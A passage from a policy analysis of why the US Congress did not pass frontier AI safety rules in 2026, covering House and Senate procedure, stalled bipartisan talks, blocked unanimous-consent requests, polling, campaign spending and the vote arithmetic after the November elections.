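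The retort applies more to Congress as a whole than to most of the critics, who belonged to the minority party throughout 2026. The speaker largely decides which bills reach the House floor. A majority of members can bypass the speaker with a discharge petition, which forces a vote once 218 members sign it. Democrats held 214 seats going into Election Day, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026), so a petition would have needed signatures from every Democrat and four Republicans.

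At least four House Republicans had signed on to bills on frontier AI. But for any one bill to pass, all the signers would have had to back it, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that none had "a critical mass of support" in mid-September. The lawmakers who criticize light regulation are partly to blame for that.

### Few specialists and many committees

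Beyer's guess that about 25 House members follow AI policy seriously may still be roughly right. He said the others did not come from technical backgrounds. The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which he co-chairs, had more than two dozen House members when it launched in November, according to Lau and colleagues, though members can join a caucus without following its subject closely.

Twenty-five people are enough to write a law. Few members understand the details of banking or aviation rules either, and most follow colleagues they trust on such subjects. Lack of interest is a bigger obstacle when a bill's sponsors need their leaders to give it floor time. Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at a policy lunch on 15 September, three days after Amodei called for slower development, several of them told Roll Call. Sen. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Republican,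 did not expect a vote and pointed to other priorities.

Committees also compete for jurisdiction over AI. Obernolte and Trahan's draft could have gone to eight of them, and rival bills would put the Energy Department, the NSA or the Commerce Department in charge of testing. Different committees oversee those agencies, so a chair who wants influence over AI has a reason to prefer one bill to another regardless of their merits. Lofgren, who is in line to chair the House Science Committee, named AI as one of her three legislative priorities in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. The FRONTIER Act, however, is before the Energy and Commerce Committee.

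The bipartisan task force of 2024 crossed these boundaries, but Johnson refused to reconvene it, according to MS NOW's *Progressive critics raise flags about House Democrats’ AI panel’s conflicts*. The Democrats' commission has no Republican members, so it could not do the same job.

### Allies who wanted different bills

People who wanted binding rules disagreed over whether federal law should override state laws. In the Senate, Cruz insisted that a federal standard deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. Sen. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on his committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. She was not part of Cruz's talks with Thune and Klobuchar, although she had given them feedback before.

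Those talks were the Senate's best chance of a bipartisan bill because the majority leader was involved, but they had stalled by the end of September. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Cruz and Klobuchar both confirmed the committee would not act before the election. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said, adding that this frustrated him.

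Congress might not have passed such rules even if it had settled the argument over state laws. In Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*, Warner called the Thune–Klobuchar bill well-intentioned but complained that much of it dealt with reporting after an incident. "We can't wait to have an incident and then look back," he said. He wanted Congress to set safety standards by the end of the year. One statute could include both a duty to report incidents and a duty to meet safety standards, but senators who see reporting as a sensible start may regard the standards as too burdensome.

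### Opposition from the top

Most Senate legislation needs 60 votes, as Solender notes, so neither party could pass a bill alone. The same rule makes it hard for Republicans to override state AI laws without Democratic votes.

The House passes bills by simple majority, and its leadership was the main obstacle there. Johnson had "largely deferred to the White House", according to The Korea Times' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press story. He signalled in September that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past Election Day. Roll Call quotes him saying the companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate". Much of his argument was against a moratorium on AI development, which most of the critics had not proposed.

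On 29 September, President Trump vowed that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI, which he expects to outdo the industrial revolution, according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*. Such statements can discourage legislation without a veto, because Republican members see little point in a difficult vote on a bill he will reject.

Some Republicans would probably have been reluctant to pass such rules under any president. Rep. Roger Williams of Texas told Reuters that he would first let the private sector compete and grow. Rep. Ralph Norman of South Carolina acknowledged that voters wanted guardrails but said these would take a lot of time, and added, "I'm for limited government."

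According to the Associated Press story, Congress and the White House acted quickly during the 2007–08 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. In both cases, the president was working with the other party on a response. In September 2026, companies, researchers and members of Congress raised the alarm, while the president called it a hoax.

### Two requests for unanimous consent

A senator can ask for unanimous consent to pass a bill without committee review, debate or a recorded vote. The request fails if any senator objects. Senators use the procedure to pass uncontroversial bills and to make opponents object in public.

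Sen. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act on 16 September. The bill would have required advanced models sold in the United States to have a company-controlled kill switch. Sen. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul feared that an open-ended rule would cover ordinary software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into systems that analyse prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI instead. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause more delay.

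Paul's worry about scope was reasonable, but a narrower definition could have addressed it. A bill that covered only models trained with computing power above a set threshold, as California's law does, would not affect most medical software.

Warner's request on 29 September was more ambitious. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) calls the bill the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have had to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release, compared with the June order's optional period of up to 30 days. They would also have had to write safety plans and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours for those that posed an imminent threat to national security.

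Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the department too much power, and said that Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner". He had some grounds for calling this hasty, since Roll Call reported that the bill did not yet have a number. A committee hearing might have exposed drafting mistakes of the kind found in other AI bills. But Cruz chairs the committee that would normally hold that hearing, and his own talks had just stalled.

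Even if he had stayed silent, Warner's bill would not have become law that week, because the House had already left and Trump would still have had to sign it. The request did show publicly that the bill had at least three Democratic supporters, Warner, Schatz and Kim, and that the Republican chairman opposed it.

Few of the bill's supporters seem to have thought the matter urgent enough to cancel the recess. Schatz, a co-sponsor, said the Senate should return before the election if AI caused a "catastrophic event". Otherwise he wanted to take up the issue in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

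### What voters said

An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64% of Americans thought AI had been developing "too fast", according to the Associated Press. This supports the critics' claim that the public is uneasy. It is weaker evidence that the public supports a particular law, since a person could give that answer and want the companies to slow down voluntarily.

Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in a November NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice. Crowell & Moring, presumably citing the same poll, report that 56% called "AI and data centers" a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress.

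The wording combines two issues. Someone who voted because a data centre had raised the local electricity bill would count towards the 56%, even if they had never heard of a frontier model. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, which suggests that many were thinking about the buildings. The question also did not establish which way the issue influenced their votes.

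An Associated Press report in The Korea Times attributes the Democrats' victory to anger over high prices and the Iran war, and to concern about corruption. The party's plans for its first 100 days start with health care and the cost of living. AI regulation will compete with these for floor time, even under leaders who favour it.

### Campaign money

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Just after the election, more than 50 advocacy groups accused one, the industry-backed Leading the Future, of "pouring millions into derailing regulatory oversight", as Bolden paraphrases them in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*. The groups wanted Democratic leaders to deny committee chairs to the industry's allies and to candidates who took such money.

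An opponent's estimate of "millions" for one committee can't show how much each side spent. On the other side, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which helped to organise the letter, had also run advertisements.

A member's financial ties also do not reliably predict what that member will propose. MS NOW reported in December 2025 that critics objected to Gottheimer's place on the Democratic commission because he was a former Microsoft executive with millions of dollars in the company's stock. He said an independent manager controlled his investments. Eleven months later he introduced a bill to make NSA review of frontier models mandatory, a requirement Microsoft might not have wanted. Industry spending may have made some members cautious, but the senators' stated disagreements over state laws and the regulator's powers would have been enough to stall the September bills.

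### What the elections changed

Democrats won both chambers in November and take control on 3 January 2027. They will have 260 House seats, their most since 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota U.S. House district following recount* (2026). Reports from late November give 259 because the Minnesota recount was unfinished, and the state was due to certify the result on 8 December. CBS News' *After recount, Democrat Jake Johnson flips Minnesota House seat in major upset* puts the Republicans at 173, and two Louisiana seats go to runoffs on 12 December. Democrats will hold the Senate 56–44, presumably counting independents such as Sanders.

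This removes Cruz's chairmanship and Johnson's control of the House floor, but the Senate's 60-vote rule and Trump's veto remain. Congress can override a veto only if two-thirds of those voting in each chamber agree. The table assumes that every member votes and that all Democrats vote together.

| | House (435 members) | Senate (100 members) |
|---|---|---|
| **Democratic seats** | 260, plus up to two from Louisiana | 56 |
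| **To pass a bill** | 218 votes: no Republicans needed, and Democrats can lose at least 42 of their own | 60 votes to end debate: 4 Republicans |
| **To override a veto** | 290 votes: 30 Republicans, or 28 if Democrats win both runoffs | 67 votes: 11 Republicans |

Democrats would therefore need about one in six House Republicans and a quarter of Senate Republicans to override a veto. Each Democrat who voted no would raise the number of Republicans needed by one, while absences would lower the total number of votes needed.

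At least seven current House Republicans have sponsored or backed one of the frontier bills or signed September's letter: Obernolte, Lawler, Maloy, Moran, Houchin, Franklin and Fitzpatrick. Even if all seven return in January and agree on one bill, Democrats would still need 21 to 23 more Republicans. In the Senate, Hawley and Kennedy have each proposed binding rules, and Thune and Cruz say they want a bill. Those four could supply the 60th vote, though Cruz has already rejected Warner's version. Overriding a veto would take seven more votes than that.

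A large majority for an AI-related bill is possible. In November the Senate voted 73–25 to advance a bill on energy permits that also deals with the cost of data centres. But voting to begin work on a bill is much easier for a Republican than voting to override a Trump veto. In his first term Congress overrode one of his ten vetoes, on the annual defence bill, which members of both parties considered essential.

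Many Republicans want a single national standard, so a bill that lets states set stricter rules may lose some of the votes it needs. If the sponsors restore preemption of state laws to win those Republicans, they may lose Democrats.

Trump might sign a mild bill, especially one that overrides state laws, since he has asked Congress for a national standard. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House's March framework. According to the article, the framework's goals include protecting children, holding down electricity costs and preventing censorship. A law that met all of these goals could still let a developer release a frontier model that nobody outside the company had examined.

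Sponsors could instead attach frontier rules to a bill Trump wants. In early December, members were similarly trying to use the defence bill to limit sales of advanced chips to China. Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding chip restrictions, according to Lau and colleagues.

Rules on the models themselves seemed unlikely to pass in the lame-duck session. Kennedy had said in September that passing an AI bill during the session would probably be "impossible" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). On 4 December the Associated Press still found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into final legislation. Bills that have not become law by 3 January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

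### A special committee on AI?

Lieu has privately urged Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI, Solender reported. Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, had not ruled one out as of October. But some incoming chairs were lobbying against the idea in November to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland backed a joint committee with the House. He lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer on 1 December, and Schumer has not said whether he supports one.

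The chairs have an obvious interest in keeping their jurisdiction, but a new committee might also slow legislation. Select committees often lack the power to send bills to the floor. One that could only hold hearings would add more of them and leave the FRONTIER Act with Energy and Commerce. The House could give the new committee a stronger role, like that of the 2002 select committee that combined the work of a dozen standing committees into the bill that created the Department of Homeland Security. Leaders will make most of these choices informally before the House adopts its rules in January, according to The National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections*.

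The new majority will also be able to investigate without Republican votes in the House or Trump's signature. Committees can subpoena OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack, including those from the period that METR and Redwood agreed not to examine. They can also demand the voluntary framework from the agencies that wrote it. The White House may refuse, and courts can take more than two years to settle such a dispute, by which time Democrats may have lost their majority.
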